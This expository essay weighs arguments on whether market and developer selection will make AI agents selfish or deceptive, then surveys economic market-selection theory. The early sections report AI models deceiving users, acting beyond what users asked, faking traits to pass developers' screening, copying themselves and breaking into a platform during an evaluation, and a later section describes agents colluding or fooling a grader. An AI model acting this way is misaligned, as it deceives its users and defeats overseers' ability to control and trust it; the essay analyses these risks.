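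They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks much of the apparent deception in language models comes from their ability to continue a story. A model given a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will profess love in a romance. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether the deception comes from evolution or from training, and that a system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself with variations.

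In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that biologists speak of deception only where the deceiver has something to gain. A moth's false eyespots help its genes spread, even though the moth understands nothing. He says a deployed language model has no such stake, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That may be roughly right for a chatbot in a test scenario, but it is wrong for many commercial agents. When Ben's bluffs raise his profits and his friends copy his set-up, the bluffs have helped the set-up spread, which is the kind of feedback loop Boudry says is missing. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately built such a loop when they copied the prompts of their most profitable agents.

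A cleverer agent might also work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would subvert domestication, but the agent would already need to be selfish to do it, so they argue that the pretence can't explain the selfishness. Selection could produce it only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers never responded effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. They leave aside the possibility that training produces deceptive models directly, since that would not be natural selection.

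Training seems to have produced a deceptive model in a recent case. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help.

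This is the best evidence for the breeder's view. A company under heavy competitive pressure gave up a launch because it disliked a model's conduct. But the bad traits appeared in a line of models that OpenAI had been domesticating all along. In the terms of Price's equation, the transmission term increased deception, and selection then removed the result. The case may also illustrate the trade-off between usefulness and controllability that Müller and colleagues mention in their reply. A developer who trains a model to work alone for long periods may also get a model that sometimes fails to check back, because the two traits are closely related.

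How good must the screening be? Suppose that customers' choices make a ruthless type grow by a fraction *g* more than an honest type in each round, and that developers catch and remove a fraction *d* of the ruthless agents. The ruthless share falls if

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*) < 1

With an advantage of 20%, developers need to catch only a little more than one in six each round. Fairly crude screening could therefore hold ruthlessness down, which helps Boudry's case. But skilful hiders could still spread, as resistant bacteria do. If developers catch only 5% of them, their fitness is 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14. (All these figures are invented.)

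As Müller and colleagues warned, breeders who judge by behaviour can also miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen, while customers who give the model a million tasks a day would see it about ten times daily. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by outward traits, and he accepts that doing so carries some risk. The analogy is little help in estimating that risk, because a dog with a hidden flaw can bite the people near it, whereas every copy of a popular model has the same flaw.

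### How complete is human control?

Boudry and Friederich's optimism was always conditional on human supervision. They would expect selection to favour selfishness, as Hendrycks does, if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing for computing power and money unsupervised. Boudry thinks some systems probably will go feral eventually, through accident or malice. Rather than a catastrophe, he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones.

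Müller and colleagues think the danger is closer, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They grant that this ability did not come from evolution, but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry maintains that AI systems have been totally domesticated for their entire existence. That is hard to reconcile with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of what its agents do while still controlling which models it trains and sells. The break-in did not make the agents feral, which would require them to reproduce in the wild.

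The two sides also differ over what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution also does harm, and blames it for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. But he accepts that catastrophic, irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less in practice than in theory.

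Neither side gives a way to tell when breeding has turned into something else. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for five properties:

- the system can create new instances of itself without a person's help
- changes to prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models
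- something selects among the variants, such as profit, engagement or success at evading controls
- the system can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud account

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each version's ancestry, make every variant revocable, and run shutdown tests before release. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised. These are mostly prohibitions and procedures rather than the numerical thresholds the paper's title suggests, but they make the question easier to investigate.

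By the same checklist, an ordinary business could also drift away from breeding without any agent escaping. Ben's friends now copy his set-up by hand. Suppose one of them wrote a program that found the best-earning prompt every night, had a language model reword it, and put the new version to work on bicycle listings in the morning. The system would then have all five properties. Its owner could still switch it off, but might never read the prompts and would have no particular reason to look while profits were rising.

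## The view that survival in a market proves little about character

Hendrycks and Boudry both try to work out which traits competition will reward, but some economists think survival in a market is poor evidence of an agent's disposition. Markets reward making money, and agents of many dispositions can do that. For example, a program that copies the best-earning prompt every night doesn't record why that prompt earned the most. The prompt may have made the agent a good liar or a trustworthy partner, or the agent may have been lucky that somebody listed an underpriced bicycle that day.

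### Luck and imitation

The classic statement of this view is *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). Armen Alchian pointed out that a firm survives by making a profit, but the profit need not be the largest possible. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", he wrote. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

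In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, different travellers would get through, although nobody had learned anything or changed course.

Even very long survival can be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian reports that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if their heirs took over, a dozen or so after a thousand. (The usual approximation, that a fraction √(2 ÷ π*n*) of pairs remain after *n* tosses, gives about 80 and 8.) So a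 firm's survival for a hundred years doesn't prove skill unless one knows how many firms started and how large their gambles were.

The same goes for trading agents. If 1,000 of them each have an even chance of beating the market in any month, about 16 will beat it six months running. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are ruthless and that this has no effect on their returns. The 16 winners might easily include three ruthless agents or none. If owners copied only the winners, the ruthless share would then nearly double or fall to zero by chance, a kind of change biologists call drift.

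Alchian thought that firms imitate one another because they can't calculate the best policy. They look for what successful firms have in common and copy it, whether or not it caused the success. Some copy badly, and sometimes a mistake is profitable and other firms copy it.

He also noted that how common a behaviour is depends on how often anyone tries it, as well as on how well it does. If developers trained nearly every model to refuse to lie, honest agents could be common even in a market where lying would have been more profitable.

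Alchian still thought economists could make predictions. Suppose wages rise and every manager says in a survey that they never adjust their workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and fail less often, so the average firm will come to use less labour. An economist who knows what the market rewards can predict this without knowing anyone's motives. But the prediction covers only the surviving firms' use of labour, not their other traits.

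### From survival to rationality

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman drew the bolder conclusion that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns. He compared firms to leaves, which grow roughly as if each had worked out where it would get the most sun, though leaves can't reason. He argued that managers may set prices by habit or guesswork, but firms whose decisions happen to match those of a profit maximiser will prosper and expand, while the rest lose money. Friedman gave even more weight to how well the assumption had worked in practice, but the argument from selection became its best-known defence.

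In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the general claim that competition drives out firms or traders that do not act as if they were rational. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) describes two ways this might happen. Badly run firms may earn too little to fund their own operations, or they may fail to attract investors.

Hendrycks's argument that agents with fewer scruples have more options depends on something like this hypothesis. The extra options help an agent spread only if markets penalise agents that miss their best option. If agents can do reasonably well for years without coming close to their best option, honest agents can too.

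Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, showed in 1962 that some of the order in markets requires no rationality at all. Cosma Shalizi explains the reasoning in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). Suppose shoppers have $60 each and spend a random share of it on coffee, with every share equally likely. On average they spend $30 on coffee, which buys three bags at $10 or two bags at $15. Demand falls as the price rises because a fixed budget buys less. Sellers don't have to be rational either. They can't make losses forever, so a lower price drives some of them out.

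Becker meant to defend standard economics, but Shalizi thinks the paper undermines part of it. If random shoppers and careful ones produce the same pattern, the pattern is no evidence that people are buying what is good for them. Similarly, a marketplace full of AI agents might respond to prices just as textbooks predict while the agents cheated their owners. However, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not got rid of rationality, because his shoppers take prices as given. Becker's result may not hold for agents that haggle, because they help to set the price and a random haggler could change the pattern.

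### Whether profitable routines grow

Sidney Winter, who began examining the selection argument in the 1960s, asked whether firms keep and expand the routines that make them money. They may not, because a firm that got rich from a single gamble has no routine to expand, and an owner may spend the profits rather than reinvest them. Richard Nelson and Winter later argued, in a passage Blume and Easley quote, that one routine may be more profitable than another in some market conditions and less profitable in others. Selection changes those conditions as it changes the mix of firms.

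AI agents preserve routines better than most firms do, because an owner can copy a prompt exactly. But the routine also depends on the underlying model, so the same prompt may produce different conduct if the developer replaces that model.

Blume and Easley built a model in which firms grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximisers drive out the other firms if they earn consistently higher returns and all the owners are equally patient. An impatient owner can lose this advantage by reinvesting less. Suppose Ben's agent turns each dollar into $1.20 a month and Ben reinvests 80% of the proceeds, while Ana's agent turns each dollar into $1.15 and she reinvests 90%. Ben's business shrinks by 4% a month (1.20 × 0.8 = 0.96) and Ana's grows by 3.5%.

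Selection can also favour inefficient firms when all the owners are equally patient. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms make two goods that customers want in nearly fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Two are specialists that together could produce more of both goods than the other two firms from the same inputs. But when one specialist grows too large, it makes so much of its own good that the price collapses and it takes a heavy loss. Then the other specialist expands and does the same. If customers are unwilling enough to substitute one good for the other, both specialists shrink to nothing and only the inefficient firms survive. Merging the two specialists would reverse the result, because the merged firm could divide its money sensibly between the two goods.

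### Why profit maximisers fail

In Dutta and Radner's model (*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999), a firm that maximises profit eventually fails with probability one, while some firms that don't maximise profit may last forever.

The result depends on the difference between earning money and paying it out. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of the firm's total future payouts, discounted by the interest rate. Cash reserves protect the firm against bankruptcy, but each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. Once reserves reach a certain level, another dollar kept in the firm is worth less to the owners than a dollar paid out to them. A profit maximiser therefore builds its reserve up to that level and pays out any excess. Because the reserve is capped, a run of losses will eventually use it all up.

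A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average has no such ceiling. If *m* is its average monthly earnings, *s* their variance, *w* its steady monthly payout and *y* its starting reserve, then

chance of never failing = 1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y* ÷ *s*)

as long as *w* is less than *m*. The firm may still fail early, but if it gets through the early years, its reserve will tend to grow until no plausible run of losses could exhaust it.

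How much this matters depends on how risky the business is. Take a firm that earns $10,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, when interest is 1% a month. Dutta and Radner's equations put the profit-maximising ceiling at about $152,000. A firm that starts with that much and pays out a steady $8,000 a month has a 78% chance of never failing. The profit maximiser is certain to fail, but it will last about 330 years on average, which few owners would worry about. If the standard deviation is $100,000 instead, the ceiling rises to about $760,000 and the profit maximiser's expected life drops to eight and a half years. (The firms are invented.)

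Dutta and Radner argue that investors will fund some firms that don't maximise profit, because firms differ in how much they could earn. If investors can get 10% elsewhere, a firm capable of earning 15% can offer them 10% and still have some room to build up reserves. Only a firm that could barely match the market rate has to maximise profit to get funded. New profit maximisers keep arriving and failing, while firms that never fail grow in number. After a long enough time, practically none of the firms in the market maximise profit.

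Friedman's argument holds in one special case, where anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors would then have no reason to accept less than the best return. In Dutta and Radner's model, the argument fails if copying takes any time at all. Steelworks seem far from allowing instant, unlimited copying, but AI agents come much closer because people can copy them in seconds. But an agent's profits also depend on things that copying its prompt doesn't transfer, such as its owner's cash, customers and reputation. The selection argument may therefore apply better to agents than to firms, though still imperfectly.

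The result also depends on whether one counts firms or money. Dutta and Radner mention a related model in which firms that aim at survival become the great majority, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. Similarly, a survey of AI agents in use could find that most are cautious even though aggressive ones control most of the money.

People seem to care about survival for its own sake. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Ryan Oprea put subjects in charge of simulated firms that could go bankrupt. When the most profitable policy was also fairly safe, subjects moved decisively towards it. When profit and survival conflicted sharply, they persistently hoarded cash, and the experiment's design ruled out ordinary risk aversion as the reason. Human owners may therefore keep alive some businesses that a pure profit maximiser would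 have drained of cash.

Keeping profits in reserve is no more honest or ruthless than paying them out. Suppose Ben withdraws his agent's profits every month while Ana leaves her agent's in the account. Both agents then have a bad winter, and only Ana's is still trading in spring. If hers is also the more honest agent, their friends might well conclude that honesty helped it survive, when they have only seen the value of a cash reserve.

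### Profit and productivity

Evidence from factories also shows that the market selects on profitability, which depends on demand as well as efficiency. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied American plants in industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Economists had usually measured a plant's productivity by its revenue, which mixes how much it makes with how much it charges. Foster and colleagues found that the plants best at turning inputs into goods tended to charge less, while those with high revenue for their inputs tended to charge more.

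Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves an hour and sells them at $1, while another with the same costs makes 100 and sells them at $1.30. The second bakery is less productive but takes in $130 an hour against $120, so it is more likely to survive. Customers may pay more because its bread or location is better, or because it lies about its ingredients. Its accounts would look the same in either case.

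Ranking AI agents by revenue has this problem too. An agent that sells more may be more skilful, may come preinstalled on more phones, or may exaggerate its product's merits. The plant data are good evidence that selection favours efficiency only insofar as it raises profit, but they do not show how often the rest of the profit comes from deceit.

### How strong the reward is, and how long it lasts

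Luck matters less when an advantage is large or has many chances to show. Suppose again that undetected bluffing saves Ben $2 per bicycle on average, and that his profit per bicycle varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of $40. His bluffing agent will be ahead of Ana's about 56% of the time after 20 purchases each, and about 94% of the time after 2,000 each.

This weakens Alchian's point for agents that make thousands of small, separate deals, because their owners will see the effect of even a slight advantage. It weakens the point much less for trading agents. A thousand copies of one agent that all hold the same shares will gain and lose money together, so their combined record contains little more information than a single copy's.

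Owners also choose the period over which they measure profit. Suppose an agent earns an extra $5 per sale by hiding faults, but each of those sales costs its owner an average of $8 in refunds three months later. An owner who copies the top-earning agents every month will spread that agent. An owner who waits for a full year's accounts will drop it, unless a new model has already replaced it.

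## When markets drive out traders with false beliefs

Since the early 1990s, economists have proved that the market selection hypothesis holds in markets that meet certain conditions. In these markets, traders with accurate beliefs end up with nearly all the wealth. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who also built the model in which inefficient firms outlast specialists, did much of this work.

The traders in these models bet on uncertain events and then spend or reinvest their winnings. They can't lie to one another or break a contract, so the theorems concern the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and don't bear directly on its honesty. A trader vanishes if its share of total wealth shrinks to zero, survives if its share does not, and dominates if its share grows to one.

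### The Kelly rule

Suppose traders A and B bet on tosses of a fair coin. A believes the coin is fair, and B believes it lands heads 60% of the time. Each starts with $100 and bets all their money on every toss, dividing it between heads and tails according to their beliefs. On the first toss, A puts $50 on each side, while B puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. They then split the $200 pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side. If the coin lands heads, B gets $109.09 and A gets $90.91. If it lands tails, B gets $88.89 and A gets $111.11.

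Heads therefore multiplies B's wealth relative to A's by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. After one of each, B has 96% of the relative wealth it started with. B may get ahead during a lucky streak, but heads and tails come up about equally often in the long run, so B's relative wealth halves about every 34 rounds.

In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley analyse a general version of this example. A ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads costs the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities the traders assign to heads, which is 55 cents in the first round. If the coin lands heads, each trader's share of wealth is multiplied by the fraction it staked on heads and divided by that price. This is the replicator rule, with the fraction staked as fitness and the price as average fitness. The economist Thomas Norman has shown that shares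 of consumption follow the same dynamics in a broader class of models with logarithmic utility.

The formula is also Bayes' rule, so the price moves exactly like the forecast of a statistician who started out equally confident in A's theory and B's. But selection can't make the price more accurate than the most accurate trader. If nobody believes that the coin is fair, the trader whose belief is closest to the truth ends up with almost all the money, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken estimate.

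A bets to maximise the expected growth rate of wealth. This is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. A trader who divides all their money among the possible outcomes follows the rule by staking on each outcome a share equal to its true probability. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth, as the Kelly rule does, eventually own everything. Sandroni, summarising their result in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), points out that if nobody does so, the trader who prospers most need not be the one who predicts best.

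A rational trader can therefore lose to an irrational one. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The table compares three gamblers who stake all their money on every toss. The cautious one knows the true odds but hates heavy losses, so it spreads its stakes more evenly. (Its split is the best one for somebody with a relative risk aversion of 3. That is a standard measure of caution, on which a Kelly bettor scores 1.)

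| Gambler | Believed chance of heads | Stake on heads | Typical growth per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly bettor | 70% | 70% | 8.6% |
| Cautious and correct | 70% | 57% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | 80% | 80% | 5.6% |

The overconfident gambler is wrong about the coin, but its wealth still grows faster than the cautious gambler's because its bets happen to be closer to the Kelly rule. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) concludes more generally that traders who follow irrational rules can drive out rational ones, even if everyone saves at the same rate.

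### The survival index

People usually choose how much to save as well as what to bet on. Sandroni studied traders who make both choices as well as they can, given their beliefs, and *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studied them more generally. Both sets of results require a complete market, in which traders can bet on or insure against every future event, and a fixed limit on total wealth.

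Under these conditions, a trader's fate depends only on its patience and the accuracy of its beliefs. Economists measure patience by a discount factor. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 values consumption in the next round at 95% of the same consumption now. The two qualities combine in a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy

Relative entropy measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is the average of log(true probability ÷ believed probability) over the possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. For B it is

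0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.0204

in natural logarithms. For A it is zero. If one trader's index is higher than everyone else's, all the others vanish.

The proof starts from how traders shop in a complete market. They can buy consumption in advance for any particular history, meaning any sequence of heads and tails up to some round *t*. A trader keeps buying consumption in a given history until a little more is no longer worth its price, at which point

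(discount factor)^*t* × believed probability × marginal utility = constant × price

Marginal utility is the value to the trader of a little more consumption, which falls as it consumes more. The probability is the one that the trader assigns to the whole history. Both traders face the same price, so dividing B's equation by A's removes it:

B's marginal utility ÷ A's marginal utility = constant × (A's discount factor ÷ B's discount factor)^*t* × (A's probability ÷ B's probability)

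Over many rounds, the law of large numbers makes the share of heads approach its true probability. The logarithm of the right-hand side therefore grows by an average of A's survival index minus B's per round. If A has the higher index, the ratio of marginal utilities rises without limit. A's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because A can't consume more than the economy's total, which is bounded. B's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if B's consumption shrinks to zero.

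Risk aversion, which determines how steeply marginal utility rises as consumption falls, affects how fast B's consumption goes to zero but not whether it does. If both traders have logarithmic utility, B's consumption halves about every 34 rounds. If B's relative risk aversion is 4, B's consumption halves about every 136 rounds once A owns nearly everything.

Traders who choose their own savings rate can make up for slow growth on their bets by consuming less. The cautious gambler in the earlier table could not do this because its savings rate was fixed.

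Traders with different beliefs also want consumption in different histories. If 1,000 tosses produce exactly 500 heads, that history is one B considered about 700 million times less likely than A did. B will have sold nearly all its claims to consumption in such histories and used the money to buy claims in histories with around 600 heads, which almost never happen.

### Patience, ties and learning

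Patience can make up for false beliefs. If A's discount factor is 0.95, B needs a discount factor of at least 0.970 to survive, because 0.95 × exp(0.0204) is about 0.970. If B is more patient than that, it will drive A out while still believing that the coin favours heads. If the economy's total wealth is constant, heads tickets will then settle at about 60 cents, though they are worth 50. An observer who assumed that the market had selected the more accurate trader would be wrong, and would overestimate the chance of heads.

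Two equally patient traders can also be equally wrong about a fair coin, if one believes that heads comes up 60% of the time and the other believes 40%. Each head multiplies the first trader's relative wealth by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. A surplus of 30 heads over tails, which is ordinary after 1,000 tosses, would leave the first trader about 190,000 times richer than the second. A later surplus of tails would reverse their positions. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that prices keep swinging in cases like this, and that when an event has more than three possible outcomes, even a trader whose index ties for the highest may vanish if its beliefs lie between those of the traders who survive.

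Similar results hold for traders who learn. If equally patient traders all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and all eventually discover the truth, those who must estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly, and Blume and Easley's survey shows that this delay alone is enough to make them vanish. The decline is very gradual. With logarithmic utility, the relative wealth of a trader with one extra quantity to estimate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so it takes 100 times as many rounds to shrink tenfold. The theory of learning is also less secure than the rest. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, about traders who learn and differ in patience. The derivation above, for traders with fixed beliefs, does not depend on that theorem.

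### How far the theorems reach

Selection against small errors is very slow. If B put the chance of heads at 51% rather than 60%, its error would be a tenth as large, but its relative entropy would be a hundredth as large, at 0.0002. Its relative wealth would then halve about every 3,500 rounds, or nearly fourteen years at one bet per trading day. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), which analyses investors with mistaken beliefs about economic growth, also found selection "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. AI agents might speed up selection by betting every minute, if the bets are independent.

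The result also depends on total wealth being bounded. If the economy keeps growing, A's consumption can grow forever and its marginal utility can fall to zero, so B's marginal utility no longer has to rise. A's marginal utility falls faster if A is more risk-averse. Blume and Easley therefore adjust the index, in effect by subtracting relative risk aversion times the growth rate. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a round, A's relative risk aversion is 4 and B's is 2. Growth then lowers A's index by about 0.08 and B's by about 0.04. The difference of about 0.04 is larger than B's error of 0.0204, so if the two are equally patient, B dominates and A vanishes.

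Blume and Easley note that this effect would occur even in an economy with no uncertainty, so it isn't really about risk. In these models, the number that measures a trader's caution also measures how reluctant the trader is to let its consumption rise over time. In a growing economy, a trader who is more willing to wait for the growth ends up with more of it.

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev 2012) likewise found that the less risk-averse trader survives in a growing economy. In some of its cases, a trader who wrongly dismisses a useful public signal as noise outlasts one who trusts the signal too much. The market for AI agents is growing quickly, so the adjusted index is probably a better guide to it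 than the original.

The number of traders can matter too. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, studied a market with a continuum of traders, which idealises a very large crowd. Risk attitudes again affected survival, and lucky traders with false beliefs could beat skilled ones, but prices still became efficient. This supports Alchian's point about luck, since a market can look as if experts run it when many of the survivors were just lucky.

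Real markets are also incomplete, which gives traders with false beliefs further ways to survive.

### What generosity costs

Blume and Easley did not use the model with fixed savings rates to study generosity, but it is simple to extend. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both know that the coin is fair and place identical bets, but Ana's agent gives away 2% of its wealth after each round and gets nothing in return. Its wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.98 every round, a loss of log(1 ÷ 0.98) = 0.0202 in growth. B lost almost exactly as much by believing that a fair coin landed heads 60% of the time. Ana's relative wealth also halves about every 34 rounds, and after 340 rounds it is about a thousandth of what it was.

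An honest agent would lose as much if telling the truth meant forgoing 2% of its wealth each round. This kind of market would therefore eliminate a mildly cooperative agent about as fast as a badly misinformed one. If Ana's generous agent competed against a selfish agent with B's beliefs, neither would gain on the other for a very long time.

The calculation assumes that gifts bring nothing back. If giving away 2% made the remaining wealth grow by at least an extra 2.04% or so, through returning customers or better terms from suppliers, the gift would pay for itself (0.98 × 1.0204 is about 1). So whether a cooperative agent vanishes may depend on a fairly small amount of repeat business.

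It also assumes the gift comes out of money Ana would otherwise have reinvested. Suppose Ben spends 4% of his agent's wealth on himself each round, while Ana spends 2% on herself and gives 2% away. Their agents' wealth then grows equally fast. Selection in this model depends on how much money leaves the account, wherever it goes, so a generous owner who spends little on herself can keep up with a selfish one who spends more. A rule that made every agent give away 2% would also leave their relative wealth unchanged.

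Selection for accurate beliefs can favour one kind of ruthless agent over another. Ben's agent bluffs whenever it expects the gain to outweigh the risk of exposure. An agent that badly underestimates that risk will also make bluffs that lose money on average, so competition would tend to remove it. An agent that estimates the risk correctly and lies only when it is safe would avoid those losses.

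### An economy of language-model agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea in *Economy of Minds* to language-model agents that bid for the right to work. The agents all ran on the same model but had different prompts, which determined when each agent would offer to act and what it would do. At each step of a task, the willing agent with the highest bid acted and paid its bid to the previous agent. The last agent to act collected the reward for the result. An agent could therefore make money by leaving the task in a state that another agent would pay to take over.

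Agents also paid rent from time to time, and the system removed those that ran out of money. It then created new agents, either by varying the prompts of rich ones or by revising the prompts of failed ones. The first time a new agent was willing to act, it bid slightly more than its rivals so that it would win at least once. Its bid then stayed fixed.

Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of acting. Suppose acting brings in $10 on average, counting the reward and the next agent's payment. An agent that bids $11 loses an average of $1 each time it wins, so with $50 in reserve it will go bankrupt after about 50 wins. An agent that bids $7 makes an average of $3 each time, but newcomers will bid slightly more and take its work until bids are close to $10. The theorem assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, average payoffs stay the same and good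 newcomers keep arriving. A bid here plays much the same role as a belief in Blume and Easley's models, and agents that overestimate the value of their work lose their money.

In experiments, the system improved on weak starting agents, but its best scores make the improvement look more consistent than it was. On a set of competition mathematics problems, agents that could write only short answers began at 15.9% and reached 57.0% in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that a single agent using the same model scored without the length limit. On a 20-question test about company finances, accuracy rose from 45% to 60%, a gain of only three correct answers.

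When the researchers removed the auction from the finance system, average accuracy fell only from 52.5% to 48.0%. Without the step that amended failed agents' prompts, it fell to 26.0%. Learning from bankruptcies may therefore have contributed more than the bidding.

Qi and colleagues also prove that "malicious" agents go bankrupt, but they define a malicious agent as one that bids more than its actions bring in. An agent that fooled the final grader would collect the reward like any other, and it would count as a useful specialist if its bid was low enough.

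Groups of agents can escape bankruptcy by supporting one another. Payments between members don't change a group's total wealth, so its survival depends on whether it loses money to outsiders. Suppose each round four colluding agents together gain $10 from the rest of the economy, while a fifth contributes nothing and loses $2. The four can pay the fifth enough to keep it solvent indefinitely. Qi and colleagues prove that a cartel will die out if every group of its members that might remain would lose money to outsiders. A cartel that at least breaks even may persist, and could even become a monopoly.

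## How noise traders survive

Noise traders are people who trade on false beliefs about an asset's returns or risk, which might come from a broker's tip or a pattern in a price chart. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which they can earn more, on average, than the rational investors who bet against them. Friedman had argued in 1953 that such traders can't distort prices for long, because they would have to buy high and sell low, and would lose their money to people who knew better.

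### Why rational investors hold back

The model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend, say 5 cents a year. One is a bond that anyone can buy or cash in for $1. The other is a share in fixed supply. Since the two pay the same, the share ought to cost $1 as well.

People invest when young and sell their shares to the next generation one period later. Some of them are noise traders, who misjudge the share's next price by an amount that changes unpredictably from one generation to the next. The rest are rational investors, who know exactly how large the current noise traders' error is but can't predict the next generation's.

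Suppose pessimistic noise traders have driven the share down to 90 cents. A rational investor who buys it has to sell next period, when the noise traders may be even more pessimistic and the price may be 80 cents. This risk comes entirely from the noise traders' unpredictable opinions. Because of it, the investor buys some shares, but too few to bring the price back to $1.

An investor who could wait for noise traders' pessimism to pass would run much less risk. But De Long and colleagues point out that real money managers face frequent performance reviews, which can make them care about short-term results. A trading agent whose owner checks its results every month is under much the same pressure.

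This risk puts rational investors off, so the share can be cheap on average and pay more than the bond. Noise traders who are optimistic on average own more of it and collect more of the extra return. The gap between a noise trader's average return and a rational investor's is

gap = *b* − (1 + *r*)² × (*b*² + *v*) ÷ (2 × *a* × *n* × *v*)

where *b* is the noise traders' average overestimate of the next price, *v* is the variance of their misjudgements, *r* is the interest rate, *a* measures how much everyone dislikes risk, and *n* is the noise traders' share of the population.

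The *b* at the start is the "hold more" effect, the gain from owning more of an asset that pays well. The *b*² reflects price pressure, because optimists bid the share up and so lower its return. The *v* in the numerator is Friedman's effect, since noise traders buy most heavily when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high. The *v* in the denominator shows how noise traders "create space" for themselves. When their opinions vary more, the share is riskier and rational investors bet less against them, which reduces the two losses.

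The table shows the gap for invented numbers. The interest rate is 5%, half the traders are noise traders, their misjudgements have a standard deviation of 2 cents, *a* is 150, and there is one share per trader.

| Average overestimate | Noise trader's extra return |
|---|---|
| 0 cents | −0.7 cents |
| 1 cent | +0.1 cents |
| 2 cents | +0.5 cents |
| 3 cents | +0.6 cents |
| 5 cents | −0.3 cents |

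When the noise traders' overestimate is 2 cents, the share costs 66 cents on average and pays 1.7 cents more than the same money would earn in bonds. Noise traders hold about 1.37 shares each, and rational investors hold 0.63. The difference in holdings earns the noise traders 1.27 cents, but their bad timing costs them 0.74 cents, so they end up 0.53 cents ahead of the rational investors.

An *a* of 150 represents an absurdly strong fear of risk. The example requires a value that high because its only uncertainty is in the noise traders' opinions, which vary little. De Long and colleagues also solve a version with uncertain dividends. If dividends have a standard deviation of 10 cents and *a* is 1.5, noise traders who overestimate by 2 cents have a similar advantage, about 0.7 cents.

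Noise traders are still worse off than rational investors by their own standards, because the extra return is too small to make up for the extra risk. Rational investors gain from having them around, since they can buy the share cheaply or ignore it. People who already owned the share when noise traders first appeared lose, because its price dropped.

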